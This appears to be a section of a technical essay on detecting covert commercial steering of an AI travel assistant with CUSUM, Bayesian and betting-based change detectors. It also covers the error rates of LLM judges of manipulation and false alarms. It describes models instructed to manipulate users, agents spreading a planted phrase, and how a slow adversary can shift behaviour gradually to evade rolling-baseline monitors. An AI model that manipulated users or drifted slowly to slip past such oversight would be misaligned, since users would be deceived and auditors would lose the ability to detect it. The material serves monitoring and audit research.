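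Suppose the sceptic always stakes 6.25% of their money. An answer that names group A turns $1 into $1.25, and any other answer turns it into $0.9375. If 20% of answers name group A, the average gain is 0.2 × $0.25 − 0.8 × $0.0625 = 0. After the five answers in the CUSUM example (another hotel, group A, two other hotels, group A), a starting dollar has become $1.29.

The two multipliers are the likelihood ratios for 25% against 20%. If the true share is 25%, a stake of 6.25% makes the bettor's money grow fastest in the long run. With a stake of 20%, the bettor would lose about 2% per answer in the long run, even though each bet is favourable on average.

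Statisticians call the sceptic's running wealth an e-process. It must never go below zero, and if nothing has changed, its expected value must be at most 1 whenever the sceptic stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the results so far. Ville's inequality then implies that, if nothing has changed, the chance of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α. For example, a sceptic who starts with $1 and bets against a true claim has at most a 5% chance of reaching $20, however long the game lasts.

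This is why an auditor may check the result after every answer. If the auditor instead repeated an ordinary 5% significance test after each answer, they would be certain to get a "significant" result eventually, even if the assistant had not changed. Xie notes that repeated prompting and selective use of outputs create this problem for language models, and recommends methods that remain valid at any stopping time.

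### From one bettor to a change detector

A single bettor is a poor change detector. While the share stays at 20%, the typical wealth shrinks by 0.7% per answer, and after ten days less than 10⁻³⁰ of the original dollar is left. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by giving the bettor a new dollar before every observation. The total wealth M follows the rule

M(t) = (M(t−1) + 1) × multiplier for answer t.

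With the stake above, this is exactly the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. The betting version also gives a limit on false alarms without simulation. If nothing has changed, the bets make no money on average, so the expected total cannot exceed the money paid in, which is one dollar per answer. If the auditor waits for M to reach 1,000,000, a false alarm therefore takes at least 1,000,000 answers on average. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) also shows that the chance of a false alarm within m answers is at most m divided by the threshold. For the first 30 days of the hotel audit, this bound is 3%.

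An auditor can also track the wealth from the best single starting date, which gives a betting version of CUSUM. At the same guaranteed threshold, this is slower than tracking the total across all starting dates, because the wealth from one date can never exceed the total. In the hotel example, it would take about 1,740 probes to detect a move to 25%, compared with about 1,120 using the total. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the total when the auditor cannot calculate a tighter threshold.

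The main advantage is that the auditor has to assume little. The chance of a mention may vary from answer to answer and depend on everything that came before, provided that this conditional chance stays at or below a ceiling. The score can also be any number X between 0 and 1, such as a rating of how favourably an answer describes group A. If the ceiling on the average of X is m, each answer multiplies the wealth by 1 + s(X/m − 1), where s is the fraction staked.

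An auditor who does not know how large the shift will be can split each dollar among several bets. Shin and colleagues did this with the results of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose chance of winning varied with injuries and form. They assumed this chance was at most 49% before a change and at least 51% afterwards. They split the money among 69 bets and required a γ of at least 1,000 games. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned to the team.

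They also ran a simulation with independent observations in which a share moved from 50% to 60%. The worst-case average delay was 91 observations for a CUSUM given both shares and 124 for a generalized likelihood-ratio test. The betting method's delay fell in between, although it was given only a range of 51% to 99% for the new share.

### Where betting methods pay for their guarantees

An auditor who is unsure whether the normal share is 20% or 20.5% can set the ceiling at 21%. This prevents the frequent false alarms that a half-point error in the baseline causes on a sensitive CUSUM chart. However, a lasting move to 21% no longer counts as a change, and detecting a move to 25% takes about 1,700 probes instead of 1,120. On the ramp, the share does not pass 21% until day 20, so the alarm would come around day 58 instead of day 38, when it would have come with an exact baseline.

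Saha and Ramdas do not need a ceiling. They run a separate game against every constant distribution that could explain the data and raise an alarm only when the bettor's wealth is large in every game. A ramp would also count as evidence, because eventually no constant share fits both its beginning and its end. The method needs enough data from before the change, since an assistant that has named group A 25% of the time from the first probe looks stable. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the baseline from a sample of normal outputs, which makes the guarantee approximate but allows the method to be used on text.

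Some auditors may want a stricter guarantee, such as at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The bettor can achieve this by putting less money on each later starting date, so that the total never exceeds one dollar. Saha and Ramdas show that the detection delay under this rule grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. If the travel assistant moved to 25% after 1,000 unchanged days, detection would take roughly twice as long as with the ordinary rule.

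The limit on false alarms holds no matter how the change begins. Shin and colleagues suggest imagining an adversary who watches the data and chooses the moment. Their bounds on the delay, however, require the observations after the change to settle into a new stable pattern that does not depend on earlier data. These bounds therefore don't cover a developer who keeps adjusting the share, although the limit on false alarms still holds.

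### Choosing between the three families

| | CUSUM | Bayesian methods | Betting methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | Baseline and a size of shift | Hazard rate and a prior for each regime | A ceiling for normal behaviour and a range of stakes |
| Guarantee | Mean time to false alarm and the shortest worst-case delay, if answers are independent and both shares are known | A correct probability of change, if the prior and model are right | Mean time to false alarm, even for dependent answers, if the ceiling holds |
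| Gradual change | Measured against a fixed baseline, but slow if tuned to too large a shift | Partly absorbed into the current regime, unless regimes have slopes or the first one is frozen | Measured against a fixed ceiling, but any rise below it goes undetected |

The families overlap more than the table shows. Saha and Ramdas cite a restarted version of the Bayesian run-length method with proven limits on false alarms and delay, and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic belongs to both the Bayesian and betting families. When the auditor sends probes in fresh sessions and has measured the baseline well, all three families detect a sudden shift with nearly the same delay.

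The choice between betting and Bayesian methods matters more when the baseline is uncertain or the answers depend on one another. Betting methods then seem the best source of alarms, particularly if the developer is likely to dispute them, because a ceiling is easier to defend than a hazard rate for steering. After an alarm, a Bayesian model with slopes is better for estimating when the change began. With either method, the auditor should keep the first months of data as a fixed baseline, since a baseline that is continually re-estimated can absorb slow steering.

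## False alarms from noisy judges, many features and innocent updates

In the hotel example, a simple text search can tell, with few mistakes, whether an answer names group A. Other kinds of steering are harder to score, such as playing down a hotel's faults or hurrying the user into booking. To catch these automatically, an auditor usually needs a judge, which is another language model that reads each answer and decides whether it is manipulative. Judges make mistakes, and these matter most when steering is rare.

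### Why most flags are wrong when steering is rare

A judge might catch 90% of steered answers and wrongly flag 5% of clean ones. If 1% of the assistant's answers are steered, 10,000 answers include 100 steered ones, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean answers. Only 90 of its 585 flags are right, a precision of about 15%. For at least half the flags to be right, the judge could wrongly flag no more than about 0.9% of clean answers.

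The same thing happens wherever people look for something rare. *HALLMARK* (2026) calculates that if 2% of the citations in a set of papers are faulty, only 4% of the citations GPT-5.1 flags will be faulty.

Srivastav and colleagues measured how often judges make both kinds of mistake. They defined ten categories of hidden intention, including false claims of expertise, invented consensus, emotional pressure, political slant and commercial manipulation. For each category they collected 400 prompts and had two small language models answer them, with instructions to manipulate the user on certain topics and behave normally otherwise. In the commercial category, for example, the models promoted Mercedes when asked about cars or Lenovo when asked about laptops. About half the answers were manipulative. Three people checked a tenth of the data, and their majority verdict matched the intended label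 at least 87% of the time in every category.

On unfamiliar topics, the simple text classifiers had F1 scores below 0.15 in several categories. F1 combines precision with the share of cases caught, and a perfect detector scores 1.

The language-model judges did better, especially when the prompt described the kind of manipulation to look for. With that description, GPT-4.1 missed 12% of manipulative answers and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. But an auditor often doesn't know what to look for, so the researchers also asked the judges only whether an answer was manipulative. The table shows the average error rates for four judges in that setting, and its last three columns apply the calculation above to those rates.

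| Judge | Manipulative answers missed | Clean answers flagged | Precision if 10% are manipulative | If 1% are | If 0.1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 52% | 3% | 64% | 14% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 10% | 45% | 7% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 19% | 32% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2% | 66% | 14% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

The judges with the fewest false flags missed the most manipulation. Listing all ten definitions in the prompt helped overall, but o3 still missed a third of the manipulative answers, and GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 29% of the clean ones.

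Commercial manipulation is the category closest to the hotel example. Even when given a description of this category, GPT-4.1 missed 32% of cases and wrongly flagged 13% of clean answers. The newer GPT-5.4 did worse, missing 51% and wrongly flagging 17.5%. If 1% of answers were manipulative, about 5% of GPT-4.1's flags and 3% of GPT-5.4's would be correct.

Some flags counted as false may be correct, because an answer could contain a different manipulation from the one the researchers intended. But the intended manipulation was overt and fitted into a single answer, so it should be easier to spot than most real steering. Later models may have lower error rates, but the rates would have to be far lower. If 0.1% of answers are manipulative, even a judge that wrongly flags one clean answer in a thousand is wrong in about half its flags.

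The flags are still useful. A person who reads only the answers flagged by the 90%/5% judge finds a steered one about every seven answers, compared with every hundred when reading at random. But one flag isn't enough evidence to accuse a developer.

### What adding up the flags changes

An auditor who only wants to know whether steering has begun doesn't need to know which flags are right. Before the steering, the 90%/5% judge flags 5.0% of answers, all of them wrongly. Once 1% of answers are steered, it flags

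0.90 × 1% + 0.05 × 99% = 5.85%.

A CUSUM tuned to this rise, with a mean time to false alarm of 1,000,000 answers, detects it after about 7,700 answers on average, or about eight days at 1,000 answers a day. By then the assistant has given about 77 steered answers, and the judge has flagged about 450 answers in all, 85% of them wrongly. A judge that made no mistakes would have found the first steered answer after about 100 answers, so the errors slow detection considerably, but even a judge this noisy can support a fairly quick alarm.

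The CUSUM responds to any rise in the flag rate, whatever its cause. If the judge starts wrongly flagging 5.85% of clean answers instead of 5%, the auditor gets the same alarm after the same delay as if someone had steered the assistant. If the judge's false-flag rate instead falls from 5% to 4.1% just as steering begins, the total flag rate stays at 5.0% and the CUSUM cannot detect the steering.

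Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system at Pinterest that faces this problem daily. A language model labels a sample of what users saw, and the company tracks the share that breaks its rules. When the judge's errors become too large to ignore, the team can apply a standard correction:

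true share = (flag rate − false-flag rate) / (share caught − false-flag rate).

For the judge above, this gives (5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 1%, which is correct. But the result is very sensitive to the false-flag rate. To measure a rate of 5% with a standard error of 0.2 points, people would have to label about 12,000 clean answers, and the estimate would be out of date as soon as the judge changed.

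Judges change when their developers replace them with new versions. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models grade the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific justification for each. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that all five version updates it examined changed how severely the judges marked essays, in no consistent direction. Neither study involved judging manipulation, where the shifts may differ in size. But a rise from 5% to 5.85% is small, so it would be optimistic to assume that an update never causes one.

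*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell a change in the judge from a change in the assistant. The auditor keeps a fixed set of human-labelled answers, called anchors, and has the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. The assistant can't affect the anchors, so if the judge's scores on them move away from the human labels, the judge must have changed. Li runs one betting test on the anchors and another on the assistant's new answers. If the anchor test raises an alarm first, or soon after the main test, the auditor attributes the change to the judge.

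Li tried this on streams of 1,200 items built from real judge scores. With 200 anchors and a re-score after every fifth item, the anchor test detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. Detection usually took around 500 items. With only 50 anchors, re-scored a quarter as often, the test detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. Using too few anchors can also cause a change in the judge to be attributed to the assistant. This happened in 48 of 60 runs of a test with a larger, artificial shift toward harsher scoring, because the sparse anchors detected the shift too late.

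Anchors miss some judge errors, because even an unchanged judge can make more mistakes when the assistant's writing changes. For example, a new version of the travel assistant might write more enthusiastically about every hotel, and the judge might mistake enthusiasm for sales pressure. Its scores on the old anchors would not change. Dobi and colleagues therefore also send a random sample of each day's items to human reviewers. When the measured share jumps, they have the model label the same items again and ask experts to check the most influential ones before accepting the rise as real.

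The simplest protection is to measure the steering without a judge when a text search or a price comparison can do it, because those methods do not change between versions as a judge model can. If a judge is necessary, an open model that the auditor runs privately is safer than a hosted one that its developer can replace. The auditor should also keep the old answers, so that one version of the judge can score both the baseline and the new data.

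### Watching many features at once

A real auditor would probably follow more than one hotel group. Suppose there are fifty, each with its own CUSUM chart that gives one false alarm per 1,000 days. If the charts are independent, the auditor will get a false alarm about every 20 days, even though every chart works as designed.

As with several charts tuned to different shifts, each chart has to be stricter. Here it must be fifty times stricter, with one false alarm per 50,000 days. At 1,000 probes a day, the average delay in detecting a move from 20% to 25% then rises from about 1,070 probes to about 1,600. For a move from 20% to 21%, it rises from 15 days to 28.

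These figures assume that every answer provides data for all fifty charts, as it does when the auditor checks each answer for the names of fifty hotel groups. If the fifty features instead belong to separate topics, such as hotels, insurance and headache pills, the same budget gives each topic only 20 probes a day. A move to 25% then takes about 53 days to detect, and a move to 21% takes more than two years. An auditor with a limited budget can therefore monitor many features only if they fall within a few topics.

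Fifty hotel groups are not independent, since an answer that names one group has less room for the others. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that betting methods can handle this dependence, as long as each chart remains valid when the auditor looks at all the charts to decide when to stop.

They also point out that no correction can guarantee a low false discovery rate, the share of hotel groups named in a report by mistake, if the auditor may publish at any alarm. Any monitor with a finite mean time to false alarm will eventually raise an alarm even if nothing changes. If the auditor publishes a report at that moment, every group in it is there by mistake. The worst-case false discovery rate is therefore 100%, and the auditor can't promise to keep it below a limit such as 5%. Delaying the first false alarm doesn't lower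 this rate, since the report is just as wrong when it comes.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas instead limit the error in proportion to the audit's expected length. To keep the false discovery rate below 5% in audits that last 1,000 days on average, the auditor allows an error of 0.05/1,000 per day. That implies at least 20,000 days, or 55 years, between false alarms when nothing has changed. By a rough calculation, detecting a move to 25% with fifty hotel groups would then take just over 2,000 probes, which is still only two days.

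One of their procedures requires less evidence for each feature when several change together. If ten of the fifty groups show strong evidence of a change, each needs only a tenth of the betting wealth that one group would need alone. This helps when a sponsor owns several brands. Methods that pool evidence across all features can detect a change even faster, but they do not identify which features changed. It seems sensible to use a pooled test for early warning and a stricter one before naming anybody.

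### Why textbook thresholds are too low

Most of the detection delays and false-alarm rates so far are based on the assumption that answers are independent. An auditor can accidentally break this assumption even when sending every probe in a fresh session.

Asking each question several times a day can make the daily count of mentions more variable. Suppose the auditor writes 100 new questions each day and asks each one ten times. Ten answers about hotels in the same small town will tend to agree. If the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.3, the variance of the daily count is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large as it would be for independent answers, and its standard deviation rises from about 13 mentions to about 24. Asking the same 100 questions every day largely avoids this problem, because the set of questions no longer changes from day to day.

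Answers on the same day can also share a cause. If the assistant searches the web, one newspaper article about group A may affect hundreds of answers one day and drop out of the search results the next. Suppose such influences move the true share up or down by about one point each day, around an unchanged average of 20%. The daily rule with a limit of 240 will then give a false alarm about every five months instead of every three years. On the CUSUM chart tuned to 21%, the mean time to false alarm falls from 1,000 days to roughly 160. To get back to 1,000 days, the auditor must raise the threshold from 5.75 to about 8.6, which increases the delay in detecting a real move to 21% from 15 days to about 22.

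*Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart* (2025) found the same effect in simulations of a chart that follows two measurements at once. The more each observation depended on earlier ones, the more often the chart gave false alarms. Betting methods can also give false alarms for this reason. On a day when group A is in the news, the auditor can expect from the morning's answers that the afternoon's will name it more than 20% of the time. The auditor has to set the ceiling high enough to allow for such days.

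Real conversations are more likely than probes to cause false alarms because each answer can affect the next. If a user asks five follow-up questions about a hotel, the assistant will probably name it five more times, so it is safer to count each conversation once. A hosted model's performance may also follow daily and weekly cycles. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) describes sending the same physics task repeatedly to one fixed version of GPT-4o. The average score varied with the time of day, in a pattern that differed between weekdays, while weekly averages hardly changed. An auditor who sends probes on Monday mornings one month and Friday evenings the next could mistake this variation for drift. Spreading the probes evenly over each week would prevent that mistake.

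The best way to set a threshold is to test the monitor on a model that hasn't changed. The auditor records several months of the model's answers, then builds thousands of artificial series by drawing whole weeks from the record at random. The auditor chooses the threshold at which these series give a false alarm every 1,000 days on average. Drawing single answers instead of weeks would destroy the correlations that cause false alarms. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) sets CUSUM limits with blocks of consecutive observations for this reason.

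A short record can still give the wrong threshold. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) reports simulations in which charts with an estimated baseline reached their intended time to false alarm in only about half of cases. The paper recommends raising the threshold enough to reach it in 90% of cases. The calibration model should also have the same search tools as the real assistant, or the record will leave out the newspaper articles. An outsider who monitors a closed assistant can't be sure that any stretch of its history is free of changes.

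Skipping this work can cause frequent false alarms. Li tested the common industry practice of comparing a recent window of scores with the baseline after every observation, using an ordinary 5% significance test. It raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. A relative of CUSUM with a threshold calibrated on 60 unchanged streams raised one in 8%. However, it detected the switch to the more lenient Gemini judge 8% of the time, while Li's betting test detected it 97% of the time.

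### True alarms with harmless causes

Even a perfectly calibrated monitor raises alarms unrelated to steering. Zhou and colleagues tested their monitors at the University of California, San Francisco, on notes that an AI scribe drafted for doctors in the 60 days before and after a known update. The adaptive monitors quickly detected that the drafts and the doctors' corrections had changed. This alarm was correct, but it flagged an improvement. Many of the rheumatologists who used the scribe said that the notes were better organised and contained less unnecessary information.

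Xie lists other causes, including new users, new kinds of questions and changes in the sources that a model searches. New users alone can produce the whole shift in the hotel example. Suppose the assistant names group A in 30% of its answers to business travellers and 15% of its answers to holidaymakers. If a third of the users are business travellers, the overall share is 20%. If that rises to two thirds, the overall share is 25%, although the assistant treats each kind of traveller as before. Fixed probes or a separate chart for each kind of user can rule out this explanation, but neither can rule out that the shift comes from an improved model or forty good new hotels.

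Harmless changes may well outnumber steering. Suppose the developer releases an update every month that noticeably changes the hotel recommendations, and steers users once every two years. Over two years, the auditor would get about 24 alarms from harmless updates, perhaps one from chance and one from steering, so only about one alarm in 26 would come from steering. The arithmetic is the same as for the judge's flags, but the auditor would have few enough alarms to investigate each one.

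### A second stage

After an alarm, the auditor should first check that the judge has not changed, as described above, and then find out which way the answers moved and who benefits. These tests need fresh probes, because the answers that triggered the alarm were selected for being extreme and are likely to exaggerate the change.

Suppose that 20 of the 50 hotel groups pay the developer a commission, and that ten groups have clearly gained share since the change. If commissions had nothing to do with it, about four of the ten would be paying groups, and the probability of finding eight or more would be about 0.6%. Such a result would be a reason for suspicion but not proof, since the groups that pay commissions may also be the ones that opened better hotels.

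To test whether users lose out, the auditor can write probes in which the right answer is clear. Each describes two equally good, equally well-placed hotels, but group A's costs 20% more. An assistant that has only learned about good new hotels has no reason to pick the expensive one. If the audited assistant picked group A's hotel in 2% of such probes before the change and in 10% afterwards, about 140 probes from each period would usually be enough to show the difference. The auditor has to send the first set before any alarm, because the old version may no longer be available afterwards. The auditor can also swap the two hotels' names, and if the recommendation follows the name instead of the price, the assistant favours the brand.

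One monitor that Zhou and colleagues tested helps describe what changed. It has a language model propose yes-or-no questions that separate old texts from new ones, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. They warn that such a description may only be correlated with the real cause, so an expert still has to interpret it.

An imperfect second stage can still be worthwhile. In the two-year example, suppose it clears 95% of the harmless alarms and recognises steering 80% of the time. About 40% of the remaining alarms would then be real steering, compared with 4% of the original alarms.

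Some cases will stay unclear because the auditor may not know who pays the developer and because, as Srivastav and colleagues note, the line between helpful persuasion and covert manipulation often depends on the user and the situation. If the auditor decides that a harmless update has moved group A's normal share to 22%, the monitor needs a new baseline of 22%. A patient adversary could exploit this by trying to get each small shift accepted as harmless.

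## What a monitor can guarantee against a slow adversary

The detection delays so far apply to shifts whose size doesn't depend on the monitor. A developer or sponsor who knows about the monitor can choose a smaller shift or spread it over more time. A slow adversary steers the assistant in steps small enough to delay or avoid an alarm. Moving slowly helps the adversary even if the auditor never accepts a new baseline, but how much it can achieve depends largely on whether the auditor compares new answers with a fixed baseline or a rolling one.

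### A fixed baseline and a shrinking shift

If the size of the shift is fixed, making false alarms rarer adds little to the detection delay, which grows only with the logarithm of γ, the mean time to false alarm. For example, if the auditor of the travel assistant tolerates one false alarm per 10,000 days instead of one per 1,000, a CUSUM tuned to a move from 20% to 21% takes about 23 days to detect that move, up from 15.

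Ramtin and colleagues studied an adversary who knows γ and chooses the shift accordingly. The result depends on γ × D, the average evidence that the changed answers would supply over one mean time to false alarm:

- If γD is large, the delay is about log(γD)/D. At a γ of 1,000,000 probes, a move to 21% has a γD of about 310.
- If the adversary keeps γD at a constant value, the delay is a fixed fraction of γ. A move to 20.1% has a γD of about 3, and the delay is 30% of γ, or about 300 days.
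- If γD is close to zero, the delay is about γ itself, so the alarm comes hardly any sooner than a false alarm would have.

If the shift shrinks as the false-alarm rule tightens, the delay no longer grows logarithmically. When the auditor makes false alarms ten times rarer and the adversary cuts the shift by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten), γD stays the same and the delay becomes ten times as long. Ramtin and colleagues call an adversary covert when the delay grows in proportion to γ.

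This limit applies to every monitor, because the theorem gives the shortest worst-case delay that any rule with the same γ can achieve. The calculation favours the defender, since it assumes a CUSUM tuned to the exact shift the adversary chose. It also assumes independent observations and a shift that stays constant once it begins. Ramtin and colleagues verify their conditions for normally and exponentially distributed measurements, and the conditions also hold for a yes-or-no score, such as whether an answer names hotel group A.

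### Damage before the alarm

A long delay may do little damage if the shift is very small, because such a shift affects very few people. Ramtin and colleagues therefore measure the damage before detection, which they define as the delay multiplied by an increasing function of the KL divergence. If that function is the square root, damage is proportional to the size of the shift times the delay. In the hotel example, that product is the number of extra recommendations group A gets before the alarm.

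A shift to 25% yields about 54 extra recommendations among the auditor's probes before the alarm, and a shift to 21% yields about 154. The smaller shift does more damage because the evidence per probe falls with the square of the shift, while the benefit to group A falls only in proportion to it. Halving the shift makes detection take up to four times as long, so the total number of extra recommendations can almost double.

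The probes harm nobody, but if the assistant also gives a million answers a day to real users looking for hotels, it gives users 1,000 answers for every probe. The table shows the resulting totals, assuming one false alarm per 1,000 days and a CUSUM tuned to the shift in each row.

| Share after the change | Average delay | Extra recommendations to users per day | Total before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
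| 25% | 1.1 days | 50,000 | 54,000 |
| 21% | 15 days | 10,000 | 154,000 |
| 20.5% | 44 days | 5,000 | 220,000 |
| 20.1% | about 300 days | 1,000 | about 300,000 |
| 20.01% | about 860 days | 100 | 86,000 |

The total stops growing once the shift is too small for the extra time to make up for it. With this monitor, no constant shift produces more than about 310,000 extra recommendations on average. Without a monitor, a steady share of 25% would produce 18 million in a year, so even a patient adversary loses most of what it could have gained by steering.

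These totals assume that the alarm ends the steering, but somebody first has to confirm the shift with fresh probes. Confirming a move from 20% to 21% at three standard errors would take about 14,400 probes, or two weeks' worth. For a move to 20.1%, it would take 1.44 million probes, or almost four years' worth. That 0.1-point shift would also be smaller than the baseline's standard error, which is 0.13 points even after 100 days of probes. The auditor would probably dismiss the alarm as false and restart the chart, and the count of extra recommendations would begin again.

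A monitor therefore limits the rate of steering more reliably than the total amount. The auditor can reasonably expect to catch a lasting rise of one point within a few weeks, so steering that continues for longer should add fewer than 10,000 recommendations a day. The auditor has no comparable assurance about a rise of a tenth of a point that lasts several years.

The largest possible total grows with the square root of γ, so allowing fewer false alarms helps a slow adversary. An auditor can halve that total by accepting four times as many false alarms or sending four times as many probes a day. A company protecting its own assistant from outsiders can reduce the total more cheaply by monitoring the answers the assistant already gives users. If the company could score all million answers a day, with one false alarm per 1,000 days, the largest possible total would fall from 310,000 to about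 10,000. In practice the reduction would be smaller because conversations are not independent and users' questions change.

These totals depend on two assumptions that warrant some caution. The square-root measure treats every extra recommendation as equally harmful, which seems reasonable for hotels. If harm grew with the square of the shift, large shifts would do the most damage even though they are detected quickly. The theorem also assumes that the shift doesn't grow over time. For the 100-day ramp in the original example, the earlier estimate was about 350 extra recommendations among the probes before the alarm. That is slightly more than any constant shift produces, but the formula behind the estimate probably overstates the delay.

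### What a rolling baseline absorbs

A fixed baseline causes trouble when the right answers keep changing. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* by Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) demonstrates this with simulated groups of AI agents that question one another and remember the answers. The main simulation had five agents and fifty questions, ten of which had answers that changed over time, such as whether a share price is up. Agents that never replaced an old memory fell to about 20% accuracy on those ten questions, no better than chance.

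The researchers reduced all the agents' answers at each step to a single number and raised an alarm when that number was more than k standard deviations from its average over a reference period. When they fixed the reference period at steps 100 to 300, the alarm went off repeatedly, although the agents were only learning. When they used the most recent 200 steps instead, the number mostly stayed within the limits.

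They then had one agent start giving a planted phrase in place of honest answers. They ran 100 simulations with no attack, 100 with an attack that built up over 100 steps, and 100 with an attack that built up over 800 steps. By the end of both attacks, the agent gave the phrase 75% of the time. To save money, they replaced the language model with a simple lookup rule in these runs. The fast attack produced clear spikes in the alarm rate at limits of 2, 3 and 5 standard deviations. The slow attack produced fewer alarms at every limit, and at 5 standard deviations it was nearly indistinguishable from no attack.

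A limit of 5 standard deviations misses most small shifts with any baseline, so the result at that setting is expected, and the comparison between fast and slow attacks at the same limit is more informative. In separate runs with real language models, the slow attack also did more lasting harm. The honest agents' accuracy partly recovered after an abrupt attack but settled at a lower level after a gradual one.

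Helm and colleagues repeated the simulation with up to 100,000 agents. In one of the largest versions, 100 attackers spread the phrase to 57% of the other agents, while the chart raised no more alarms than in clean runs. With a smaller pool of questions, a single slow attacker reached all the other agents, but the alarm rate rose by 40% to 80% in groups of 1,000 or more.

The same thing can happen with the travel assistant. Suppose the auditor compares each day's share with the average of the previous 30 days. On the original ramp, which rises by 0.05 points a day, that average stays about 0.8 points below the current share, whether the share has reached 22% or 35%.

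### The theorem and the conjecture

Helm and colleagues first prove that a chart with a rolling baseline has only a limited time to detect a sudden lasting shift. Once the reference window contains only shifted data, the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate. Their main theorem shows that, for any target below a certain ceiling, enough attacking agents can gradually push the group's behaviour to that target while keeping the chance of an alarm at each step arbitrarily close to the false-alarm rate. The closer they keep it, the longer the attack takes.

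The theorem rests on five assumptions:

- Without an attack, the monitored numbers are independent and always follow the same distribution.
- Extreme values of those numbers are very rare.
- The effect of an attack is proportional to the expected number of dishonest answers, up to some limit.
- The effect becomes more predictable as the number of attackers grows.
- The effect at each single step shrinks as dishonest answers become rarer.

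Helm and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations violate the first assumption, and they don't derive the last three from how agents behave. The theorem still describes the mechanism convincingly, because any monitor that re-estimates normal behaviour from recent data will treat a slow enough change as normal.

A CUSUM with a rolling baseline also has this problem, because the evidence it accumulates is the gap between the new answers and the baseline. As the baseline catches up, the gap closes and the sum stops growing. If the auditor tunes the CUSUM to a one-point rise, the sum climbs steadily only while the gap is larger than about half a point. With a 30-day average, a steady drift keeps the gap that large only if it is faster than about one point a month. The original ramp is faster than that and would eventually raise an alarm. A slower drift raises an alarm only by chance, though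 still more often than if nothing were changing. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline can detect slower drifts, but it also accumulates every legitimate change.

Helm and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that under suitable conditions no monitor can both accept legitimate learning without extra false alarms and catch every adversary. This seems plausible for a monitor that has access only to the assistant's answers, since an adversary's steering and legitimate learning can change them in the same way. But an auditor may have other information, such as why a change happened or which answers had no reason to change, and the most useful remedies draw on that kind of information.

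### Changing the baseline only on purpose

An auditor can keep the baseline fixed and replace it only after somebody has examined and approved a change. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, describes such a rule for agents that rewrite their own prompts, memories and tools. Tests on fresh data must show that each new version is at most a set tolerance worse than a fixed reference. Replacing the reference requires a separate test of the new reference against the old one, with its own tolerance.

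If none of the tests gives a wrong result, the total decline since the first reference cannot exceed the sum of the tolerances. Suppose the auditor of the travel assistant allows half a point for each replacement of the baseline and half a point for the current version. After four replacements, the share can be at most 2.5 points above the original 20%. If the auditor approves a two-point rise because group A has opened forty good hotels, those two points go into the log and count toward the total. An adversary can still try to get small shifts approved, but the auditor can see from the log how much they add up to.

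The guarantee requires a lot of data. Lonkar limits the chance of any wrong approval, however many tests are run, by making each test stricter than the last. With the paper's general-purpose inequality, showing that a new version has raised group A's share by less than one percentage point would take at least 80,000 pairs of answers in the first test and 170,000 in the tenth. A test designed for yes-or-no scores would need far fewer pairs. Lonkar tested the rule only on simulated numbers.

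A monitor should compare each version with the original as well as with its predecessor. In *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors*, Ariq and Shahid (2026) propose a gate that measures the KL divergence between a model and its proposed update on a set of check items, and limits the largest change on any item. They warn that individually acceptable changes can accumulate. Because KL divergence grows with roughly the square of the shift, adding up the divergences of successive updates can greatly understate the overall change. If the travel assistant goes from 20% to 25% in ten updates of half a point, the ten divergences add up to about 0.0007, but the divergence between the last version and the first is about 0.0074.

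Ariq and Shahid's experiment also shows that a strict gate can block useful learning. As data from new groups of people arrived, they updated a model that recognises physical activities from smartphone sensors. The gate reduced the average loss of accuracy on earlier groups from 1.01 percentage points to zero, but it also lowered final accuracy from 93.0% to 88.5%. Helm and colleagues describe this trade-off.

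Approving changes also requires a developer who reports updates honestly or an auditor who notices them. But a planted memory or a marketing page can steer the assistant's answers without an update, so the log may contain nothing to approve.

### Comparing over longer intervals

If legitimate changes are too frequent for a fixed baseline, the auditor can instead use a rolling baseline from further back, such as the share in the same month last year. With 30,000 probes a month, the difference between the two months' shares has a standard error of about 0.33 points, so a rise of one point would be three standard errors. This comparison therefore allows a drift of about one point a year, whereas the 30-day average allowed about one point a month. Comparing the same month in both years also removes seasonal effects, such as more questions about beach hotels in summer.

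A difference over a year is weaker evidence of its cause than a difference over a month, because more legitimate changes happen in a year. A climb of half a point a year would still often go unnoticed, and over ten years it would add up to five points. The auditor can guard against this by also comparing every month with the first, even if a difference there is only a reason to ask questions.

### Control questions and hidden probes

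An auditor can use control questions, which give an honest assistant no reason to change its answer. Li's anchors, the fixed items used to detect when a judge has changed, rely on the same idea. For the travel assistant, the auditor could describe two hotels completely and ask which is the better value, so that news about real hotels should not affect the answer. If group A's share rises on ordinary questions but stays the same on control questions, learning becomes a more likely explanation. If it rises on both, the auditor has more reason to suspect steering.

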